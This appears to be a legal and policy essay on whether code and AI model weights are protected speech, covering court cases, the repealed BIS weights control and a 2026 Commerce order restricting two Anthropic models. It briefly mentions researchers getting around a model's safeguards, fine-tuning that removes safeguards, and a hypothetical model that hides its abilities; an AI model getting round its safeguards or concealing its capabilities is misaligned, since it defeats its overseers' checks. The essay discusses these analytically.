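In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and programmers challenged this in court. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed source code for several ciphers. The department said the book was in the public domain but a disk containing the same code needed a license. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal district judge in Washington upheld the decision. He assumed the code was speech but concluded that the government was regulating it because foreigners could use it to encrypt messages, not because of any idea it expressed. In 1997, after President Clinton had moved control of most encryption exports from State to Commerce, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without ruling on the constitutional question. *Karn* is still an example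 of a court accepting the distinction between a book and a disk, but it is not binding precedent.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success. He wanted to publish source code for an encryption algorithm he had designed, but the regulations required a license first. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. As Krause recounts, the majority found that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely, test them and review each other's work. It held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials wide discretion without the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The majority expressed no view on object code. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics also used it to explain their work.

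*Bernstein*, often cited as proof that "code is speech", is not a precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide again.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export the printed textbook chapter containing one of the programs but required a license for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

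The court held that the code's practical function mattered at a later stage, when a judge asks whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate. It chose intermediate scrutiny for that stage, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court did not strike down the regulations, but returned the case to the trial court to apply that test to them, as the government had since changed them.

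In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the same test and the government's side won. Eric Corley had posted source and object code for a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, despite a federal law against distributing such tools. The court accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through either kind of code. But the law applied to Corley's program because the program could make a computer decrypt a disc, and the court held that this capability was not speech.

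These rulings explain why functional code gets weaker protection than prose. A program can do the work for a person who understands none of it, whereas someone who reads an article about picking locks still has to understand it, decide to act and do the work. The government can therefore argue that it is regulating what the program does, as it would regulate a machine, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. If the government bans an article because of what readers might learn, it is regulating the content of speech and must meet a much harder test. This is a difference of degree, because a programmer may learn as much from well-written source code as from an article.

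### The Defense Distributed litigation

Defense Distributed has spent more than a decade in court over files for printing guns. In May 2013 it posted plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department wrote that this might be an unauthorised export of ITAR technical data, and the company took the files down. The company sued the department in 2015, arguing that the requirement for approval was a prior restraint.

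In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the requirement while the case continued. The majority reasoned that foreigners would keep any files they downloaded in the meantime, even if the government later won. The majority did not decide whether the company was likely to succeed on its First Amendment claim, although a dissenting judge thought it was. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the change.

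When the federal government moved export control of many firearms to the Commerce Department in 2020, the states challenged that as well. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2021 because Congress had barred this kind of judicial review for decisions under both export control statutes. Cremean also expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions. That deference does not settle whether a control violates the Constitution, and none of these rulings decided whether the gun files are speech.

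In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions for printing a firearm, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their case.

Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. She also rejected the argument that code is protected simply because it is information. Other courts have treated navigational charts as products even though they convey information, because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass.

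Under this approach, whoever claims protection must show how someone uses the code to express something. A court looks at the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and what, if anything, the code communicates. The plaintiffs had argued in general terms that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. They had not explained which files a printer could use or what each one expressed, and they had turned down a chance to amend their complaint. The panel therefore did not decide whether the gun files are speech.

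Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how "expressive" judges find their code. The ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Its burden-of-proof rule is less favorable to those seeking protection than the rule in *Junger*, under which source code qualifies without evidence of how people use it.

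The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. According to The Shooting Wire's *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), which carries the foundation's side, the ruling created a split among the appeals courts. The ruling does conflict with *Junger*, but the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion cannot create a split, and *Corley* also held that some communication through code is not speech. Josh C, in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, reports that the petition also asks about the choice of court, so the justices could take the case without settling the status of code. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026. At the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

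Another group of plaintiffs has provided the kind of detail the Third Circuit wanted. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) sympathetically describes their suit in a Florida federal court against two California laws. The plaintiffs call their design files digital sculptures containing political jokes, including a pistol that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. They also say a printer cannot use the files directly, because the user must first run separate software and make many choices. Even if a court accepts that the jokes are speech, it could still let California regulate the gun.

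### The Berman Amendment

Congress also protected the flow of information with the Berman Amendment of 1988. It bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. Examples in the text on govinfo include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds. An American publisher can therefore sell an existing book in a country under sanctions.

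The Berman Amendment restricts only the powers that the sanctions statute grants. This mattered less before 2018, when presidents were using that statute to keep the EAR in force because the old Export Administration Act had lapsed. ECRA then gave the EAR their own statute. The Harvard Law Review therefore describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack.

That is correct for ECRA in general, but one part of the statute includes the same limit. Section 4817(b) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code directs Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies, but says Commerce may not use this subsection to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", which is where the Berman Amendment appears. Commerce cited section 4817(b)(1) in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and a lawsuit by the company Legion LegalTech argues that the models are informational materials. Even if a court agreed,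 Commerce could try to rely on its other powers under ECRA, which have no such cross-reference.

It is also unclear whether weights fit the definition. The Berman Amendment does not cover exports that are "otherwise controlled" under certain sections of the Export Administration Act. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, an online guide to sanctions law, notes that Congress repealed nearly all of that Act in the 2018 law that contains ECRA. Treasury still refers to the old Act in one of its sanctions definitions, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 582.305*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. It is therefore uncertain whether an ECRA control on weights would count as an exception to the amendment. A Justice Department rule on data transfers, in eCFR's *§ 202.226 Information or informational materials*, limits the term to "expressive material", which raises much the same question as the First Amendment cases.

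### A paper, training code and a weights file

The AI company in the earlier example published its safety team's paper but kept its code and weights private. Suppose it now wants to post the paper, the model's training source code, and its weights.

The paper is the easiest of the three, because the EAR leave the company free to post it. If BIS tried to require a license before publication, it would be restraining prose because of its content. The government would need evidence of harm at least as grave and immediate as in *The Progressive*, and it would not have the Atomic Energy Act to support its case. A finding that a model can hide its abilities would be very unlikely to meet that standard. Precise instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible would give the government a better argument, but the presumption against prior restraint would still apply.

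Training code is also outside the EAR once it is on a public website, unless it is encryption software in ECCN 5D002. In the Sixth Circuit, *Junger* would give it First Amendment protection. In the Third Circuit, the company would have a stronger case if it showed that researchers read the code to learn how the model was trained, and that its programmers wrote comments to explain their choices. A court would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at what the code can do. The government would have to show a real danger and explain why a narrower rule would not work, which is difficult if similar code is already public.

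The present rule also lets the company publish the weights file, because section 734.7 covers both technology and software. When BIS created ECCN 4E091 for model weights in January 2025, it left published weights outside the control. The company therefore would not need BIS's permission to release the weights to the public without restrictions. It is harder to say whether BIS could change this by adding weights to the exceptions, as it did with gun files.

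### Whether weights are speech

The case for protection starts with the fact that researchers exchange weights to reproduce each other's results, compare models and study how a model arrives at its answers. Nobody can rebuild a model exactly from a paper's description, so sharing the weights is often the only way to let others check a claim. Similar evidence about peer review persuaded the *Bernstein* majority. Researchers can't read billions of numbers by eye, but they can learn from them with software, and *Corley* extended protection to object code on the basis that programmers can understand it.

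A developer could also argue that it expresses its own views through a model. The developer selects the training data and decides how the model should respond to political or moral questions, which resembles editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. But in a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether such choices would still be expression if a company left them to an AI system.

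The argument against protecting weights as speech is that they look much more like a machine part than a message. A training process, not a programmer, adjusts them until the model performs well, and most people download them to run the model rather than study it. Under the Third Circuit's test, this makes weights similar to purely functional code, at least when the recipient is an ordinary user. The user does have to load the weights into other software and type a prompt, much as the owner of a 3D printer has to convert a design file. But *Corley* held that a brief human action needed to start a program does not turn its function into speech.

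This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to language models, because they usually produce text for a person to read. Restricting weights because a model can break into computers on its own regulates a function, as in *Corley*. But if the government restricts them because the model might explain how to make a nerve agent, the harm depends on someone reading the explanation and acting on it. That is closer to *The Progressive*, and the developer could argue that the rule is aimed at the content of speech. The government would reply that a weights file is a tool for generating explanations and contains no particular explanation until someone asks for one.

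The argument for protection is strongest when a developer releases weights with documentation for researchers to examine, and weakest when a company sends a finished model to a customer who only wants to use it. A court that follows the Third Circuit could protect the first release and not the second, even if the files are identical. That distinction would be hard to apply to public releases, which reach both kinds of recipient.

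No court has decided whether weights are speech, what level of scrutiny would apply if they are, or whether BIS could require a license to publish them. No appeals court has ruled on whether the firearm-file exception in section 734.7, the closest model for such a rule, is constitutional. A developer who convinced a court that weights are speech might still lose, because the courts in *Karn* and *Corley* treated code as speech and upheld the restrictions anyway.

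## Model weights, controlled when closed and exempt when published

BIS has written only one general control on model weights, which it issued in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of limits on exports of AI chips and models. The control covered weights that developers kept private and exempted weights that they published, so no court had to decide whether the government can stop publication. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. Officials who wanted to control weights again would probably start from the rule's text.

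### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the "parameters", meaning every value learned in training, including the weights, of any AI model whose training took 10²⁶ or more operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The E in the code shows that BIS classed weights as technology rather than software.

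BIS gave developers an example of how to count operations. In a simple network with N parameters, running one piece of training data forwards through the network takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Running the calculation backwards, to work out how to adjust the parameters, takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a language model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

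The count included fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, but not collecting and selecting data. BIS also accounted for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

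Suppose a company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a secret model, then 3 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller one, mostly on unpublished output from the first. Neither training run alone reached the threshold, but the smaller model's total included both runs and was at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the entry would have covered its weights.

BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, reasoning that more compute generally produces a better model if the architecture stays the same. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear and promised to consider them.

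An exporter needed a license to send these weights to any country. BIS would presumptively approve applications for 18 foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and presumptively deny all others. A license exception let companies headquartered in those 18 destinations receive weights without a license. These companies could store the weights in most other countries if their facilities met security requirements.

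The control mostly did not cover foreign staff, because the license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 destinations. The Indian member of the safety team in the earlier example could therefore have worked with the weights without a license, but a visiting foreign student not employed by such a company might have needed one.

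BIS also claimed authority over weights made abroad. The "foreign direct product" rule in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in AGORA, covered a foreign company's weights if the company trained the model in a facility whose advanced chips or computers were subject to the EAR. The claim was very broad because BIS believed that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips and had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

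### The exemption for published weights

The first note to ECCN 4E091 excluded any model with published parameters, under the ordinary EAR definition of "published". A developer could therefore put a model of any size on a public website without an export license. BIS's security guidelines for data centers also did not apply to the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

As a result, an American company that wanted to send unpublished weights to a Brazilian hospital group had to apply for a license, which BIS would presumptively refuse. But the company could post the same weights online without a license, and anyone, including the hospital group and the Chinese military, could then download them.

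A license is meant to prevent diversion, the transfer of an item from an approved recipient to a prohibited one, but it can't do this for published weights, which anyone can obtain. BIS also left open weights uncontrolled because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It concluded that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now".

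That conclusion was a policy choice about the models of early 2025, and BIS could decide differently if an open model became dangerous enough.

### Closed models built on published ones

Many companies download an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. BIS did not want to control every such model, so it set an allowance for additional training. A closed model built on a published one stayed outside ECCN 4E091 unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two limits:

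- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations; or
- 25 percent of the number of operations defined in the second note to the entry.

The second note concerned the number of operations a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. This may be fewer than the published model's developer used, because that developer may have trained it inefficiently.

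Summaries of the rule differ on these limits. BIS's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry is the legally binding part. A January 2025 commentary on Mondaq gives much lower limits of 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent. National Law Review gives the same two numbers as the entry but calculates the percentage from the operations used to train the best open model.

An example shows why the difference matters. A developer publishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It is the most advanced published model, and nobody could match it with fewer operations using published methods. One company downloads it and adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of private training, and another adds 3 × 10²⁵. Each limit gives the following result:

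| Version of the limits | Fixed amount | Share of 2 × 10²⁶ | Higher of the two | Model adding 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Model adding 3 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the entry | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25%, or 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt |
| BIS's introduction | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25%, or 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt |
| Mondaq commentary | 10²⁵ | 10%, or 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Controlled |

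Under the binding text, both companies could have exported their secret weights without a 4E091 license. A company that relied on the Mondaq figures would have applied for a license it did not need.

The second model's exemption depends on the assumption about efficiency. If published methods could match the open model with only 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 percent of that would be 2.75 × 10²⁵, and the model that added 3 × 10²⁵ would need a license. The break-even point is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 percent of which is 3 × 10²⁵. The model that added 1.5 × 10²⁵ would be exempt either way, because that addition is below the fixed amount.

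The fixed amount mattered more when BIS wrote the rule. It equals 25 percent of 10²⁶, so it was the higher limit while the second note's figure was below 10²⁶. BIS knew of no open model above that level.

### How one company's publication freed its rivals

The second note also excluded some closed models that were not derived from a published one. ECCN 4E091 did not cover such a model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model.

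Suppose a company called Alder publishes the open model in the example, raising the figure in the second note to 2 × 10²⁶. Its competitor Birch has a secret model that it trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Before Alder's release, Birch needs a license to send its model's weights abroad. Once Alder publishes, ECCN 4E091 no longer covers those weights, even though Birch has not published or changed them. A third company, Cedar, trained its secret model from scratch with 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations and still needs a license.

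Cedar is worse off than the company that added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to Alder's model. Both models took a total of 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but only the one built on published weights gets the allowance.

The exclusion did not depend on the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese company that released a sufficiently large model could have exempted an American company's secret weights from the controls. The figure also could not fall when researchers found more efficient training methods, so Birch would not later have lost its exemption for that reason.

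Birch's weights, unlike Alder's, would still have been subject to the EAR's general restrictions on destinations, recipients and end uses. Birch would also have had to either classify its own model, using published BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to classify it.

BIS explained the exclusion as relief for closed models that are less powerful than the best open one. An attacker has little reason to steal a secret model if a better one is free. But the note compared models by their number of training operations, which is only a rough guide to power. BIS observed that closed developers had private methods that got more capability from the same compute. If Birch's methods were twice as efficient as the published ones, its exempt model could be considerably more capable than Alder's, and a thief would have good reason to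 steal it.

The test could also fail by keeping controls on a closed model that was weaker than a published one. On 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that it reported was comparable to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. On a literal reading, a closed model weaker than R1 would have remained controlled if its developer had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train it.

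### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it, as reported in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). BIS therefore never enforced the license requirement for model weights under ECCN 4E091.

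Many accounts treated this announcement as the repeal itself. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported at the time that Commerce "has rescinded" the rule. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, a November 2026 commentary in National Law Review, still dates the rescission to 2025.

The announcement did not rescind the rule. The Commerce Department told GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, that it had only "initiated" a rescission and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed that the announcement was not a final action. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a chance to overturn new rules. GAO decided that the planned repeal was not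 yet subject to review under the Act, but that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Act, and BIS had not submitted it to Congress.

BIS formally repealed the controls on model weights in an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It released the text on 16 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and the rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule removed both ECCN 4E091, which had been in the regulations for about 22 months, and the foreign direct product rule for weights.

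The correct date matters to anyone who sent large closed models abroad in the meantime. In early 2026 the rule still existed, and these exporters were relying on an official promise not to enforce it. Such a promise protects exporters less than a repeal, because officials can withdraw it more easily.

### The authority that remains

The November rule removed the entry for weights, but BIS still has the authority to list them again under the Export Control Reform Act. It could do so quickly, since it issued both the 2025 control and its repeal as interim final rules, which took effect before the public had finished commenting.

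BIS can also act without a new entry, because closed weights are still subject to the EAR's general restrictions and to is-informed letters. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June 2026, even though ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations.

The rest of the November rule affects weights indirectly by making it harder to train them. A new section 744.24 requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the power to regulate providing computing power as a service. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology,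 and it had supported a bill to extend its authority.

That objection would not help a company that emailed its weights abroad, because the company would be sending a file. BIS's legal position is therefore stronger for closed weights than for rented chips. It is weakest for published weights, because controlling them would require changing section 734.7 and would face a First Amendment challenge.

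### The argument for restricting publication

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, published the last full official study of whether to use such a power, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked for it. NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. BIS cited the study when it exempted published weights six months later. The study is now mainly useful for its method, because the models it considered are more than two years old.

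The argument for restricting publication applies both to open weights and to capability research, meaning papers that explain how to make models more powerful. It has four premises:

1. Publication gives other people a capability that they did not have.
2. Rivals could not soon get the same capability in another way.
3. A control would actually keep it from them.
4. The harm avoided would be greater than the cost, including the cost to safety research.

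A restriction is hard to justify if any of these premises is false. For example, if rivals can get an equivalent model next month, it doesn't matter how dangerous the model is or how well the control works. The premises may also hold to different degrees for weights and for papers.

### What publication transfers

The first premise is well supported for weights. As BIS explained, a developer spends months and uses thousands of advanced chips to produce them, while the architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Someone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of that computing without paying for it. They can also remove safeguards more easily than users of a hosted model can, and the developer can't withdraw their access later. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains a model once and keeps its abilities permanently.

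The recipient of the weights still needs computers to run the model, and large models need expensive ones, so a small group with a single graphics card cannot do everything the developer can. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, and the group could rent the computers it needed.

A capability paper transfers less than model weights do. A new training method may let a developer reach the same performance with half the compute, but only a reader who already has many chips can use it to build a leading model. BIS relied on the same point when it chose not to control architectures and code, arguing that hostile countries and groups could not use a model without its weights, even if they had every other part.

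A paper can therefore help a well-funded foreign laboratory a great deal but barely help a criminal group. Open weights help the criminal group more than the laboratory, which might have trained an equivalent model itself.

### Whom withholding delays

The second premise concerns time, since few technical advantages last forever. If an American developer withholds its weights, another person or organisation can still train an equivalent model, steal the weights, or wait for someone else to publish a model that is just as good. Withholding only delays them until the fastest of these routes succeeds:

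delay = the shortest of (time to train, time to steal, time until an equivalent is published)

Suppose another developer will publish an equivalent model in 12 months and nobody steals the original. A government laboratory that can train its own version in eight months waits eight months. A criminal group that can't train such a model waits the full 12 months, as does a university team that wants to study the model's failures. Stronger security slows theft, but it does not affect how soon others can train or publish an equivalent model.

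The simple formula leaves out partial substitutes, although a slightly weaker public model may be good enough for an attack. It also assumes that everyone notices a release and can use it immediately. Both assumptions affect the size of the delay, but withholding weights still delays weak groups more than strong ones as long as the laboratory can train its own model before an equivalent appears. It delays a criminal group as much as an academic one with the same budget.

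Chinese releases weaken the case for restricting the publication of American weights as a policy against China. DeepSeek's release of R1 showed that a Chinese company could produce a strong model and publish it for everyone, including the people an American restriction would be meant to stop. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, published large models later in 2025. When several companies in a rival country publish competitive weights, an American ban mostly leads people to download those models instead of American ones.

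BIS assumed in its 2025 rule that increasingly powerful models would keep appearing abroad, so it controlled only frontier models, the most advanced at any given time. For a model well ahead of anything public, the second premise may hold for a while. BIS treated about 12 months as one generation when it limited the size of foreign computing clusters, which gives a rough idea of how long an advantage based on compute might last.

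Chip restrictions also make the second premise more plausible, because a rival without enough chips might take much longer to match a model that needed an enormous training run. This argument is strongest for models whose abilities come mainly from scale. R1 is evidence against relying on it too heavily, since better methods can partly replace missing compute.

Withholding a capability paper causes the longest delay for those with enough chips to use its method. These include Chinese laboratories, so restricting papers fits the aim of slowing China better than restricting weights does. But these laboratories also employ researchers who may find the same method independently, and staff who change jobs take ideas with them. The delay might therefore be short, and no official could measure it in advance.

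### Whether a control would hold

The third premise has two parts, because a control must prevent both secret transfers and public releases. For secret weights, BIS worried about even a single diversion. Anyone who obtains a weights file can copy it and send it around the world almost instantly, so one leaked copy can defeat the control. A control on machine tools, by contrast, can still be useful if a few machines are diverted.

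Experience with chip controls is not encouraging, even though chips are physical objects that officials can count. BIS described credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced chips, as data centers there served Chinese customers who could not legally buy the chips themselves. BIS says a rule from October 2023 already prohibited this, but it did not state the prohibition explicitly until November 2026.

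Closed developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, and BIS judged in 2025 that they held the most advanced ones closely. A control on secret transfers therefore mostly required what companies already wanted to do. A control on publication would need much more active enforcement because it would apply to companies that wanted to release their models.

It would also have limited reach. The government could stop an American company from posting a model, at least until a court intervened. It could claim authority over a foreign company that trained its model on chips subject to the EAR, as the 2025 rule did for closed weights. But it would have little practical means to make a Chinese developer take a file off a Chinese website, or to recover copies that people had already downloaded.

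Another weakness is the lack of lasting political commitment. The Biden administration issued ECCN 4E091 in its final week, and the next administration abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. Developers have less reason to reorganise their research around a restriction they expect to disappear within months.

Controls on papers would be even harder to enforce than controls on weights. A company can lock away a weights file, but a training method may fit into a few sentences that an engineer can explain in conversation, and the government would rarely find out.

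### The cost to safety research

Supporters of restrictions can accept some of these weaknesses and still argue for a short delay, because publication is irreversible and a developer that waits can still publish later. BIS argued similarly that releasing advanced models gradually would give researchers time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the weights spread. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even a six-month delay might give governments time to improve screening or warn laboratories.

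Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on who does the safety work in those six months. BIS noted in 2025 that open weights let small, independent groups study safety and trustworthiness, and let governments and outside researchers assess a model's risks. When a model is closed, only the developer, those who negotiate access with the developer, and anyone who has stolen the weights can work on them. A restriction on publication would therefore leave much of the research to companies with an interest in favorable results.

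Some research could continue without published weights. An outside team can test a hosted model's answers, and a developer can give selected researchers deeper access under an agreement. But a team studying how a model represents information internally, or testing whether further training removes its safeguards, usually needs the weights or nearly equivalent access. An access agreement may also give the developer a say over publication, which could make the researchers' work ineligible for the fundamental research exclusion.

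A restriction that covered only the most advanced models would hinder research less. Researchers could still develop their methods on older open models. Many findings would carry over to the restricted models, but some would not, because a dangerous ability may first appear in those models. Outside researchers could not then study the failures that most worried the government.

The fourth premise is most convincing for a temporary restriction on a particular model, if tests have found a specific and serious danger and no public model has the same dangerous ability. It is much less convincing for a permanent ban on publishing the weights of any model trained with more than a fixed number of operations. Such a ban would have caught harmless models and missed R1, and it would have continued to hinder university researchers after a rival had published an equivalent model.

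Restricting capability papers would have a less obvious drawback, because the same result often helps both attackers and developers. If a paper shows that a small amount of further training removes a model's safeguards, attackers learn a method, and developers learn that their safeguards can be removed after release. A licensing official would have to decide which use mattered more before other scientists had checked whether the result was correct.

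## Access to models and their outputs as exports

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people worldwide use the model. The Commerce Department first treated that use as an export in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person used two of its models. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court decided whether it was lawful.

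### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

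On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before the company could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

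The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared it to making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor software flaws. It later tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said they could find the same flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Lutnick's letter gave no technical details that outsiders could compare with the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter.

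On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

The license requirement for Mythos 5 later ended completely. Reuters saw a further letter from Lutnick, dated 30 June or shortly before, and its report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, says that he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that neither model needed a license any longer, even for deemed exports. In mid-July, however, S&P Global (2026) described the restriction as only "partially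 reversed".

The confusion probably arose because Anthropic reopened the two models differently. It restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and continued to discuss wider access with the government. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the general public.

Lutnick also noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models.

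### The two powers Commerce cited

Commerce usually sends is-informed letters about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives the example of letters to American chip companies about Chinese buyers that might be involved in weapons programs. The June letter instead covered every foreign person and cited two legal grounds.

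Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of ECRA, requires Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as an is-informed letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, as published on govinfo, several departments identify technologies together. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would slow its development in the United States, and whether they would stop it from spreading. The process must also include a public comment period.

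*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces a letter in which two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. That explanation does not address subsection (a), which concerns how the government identifies a technology.

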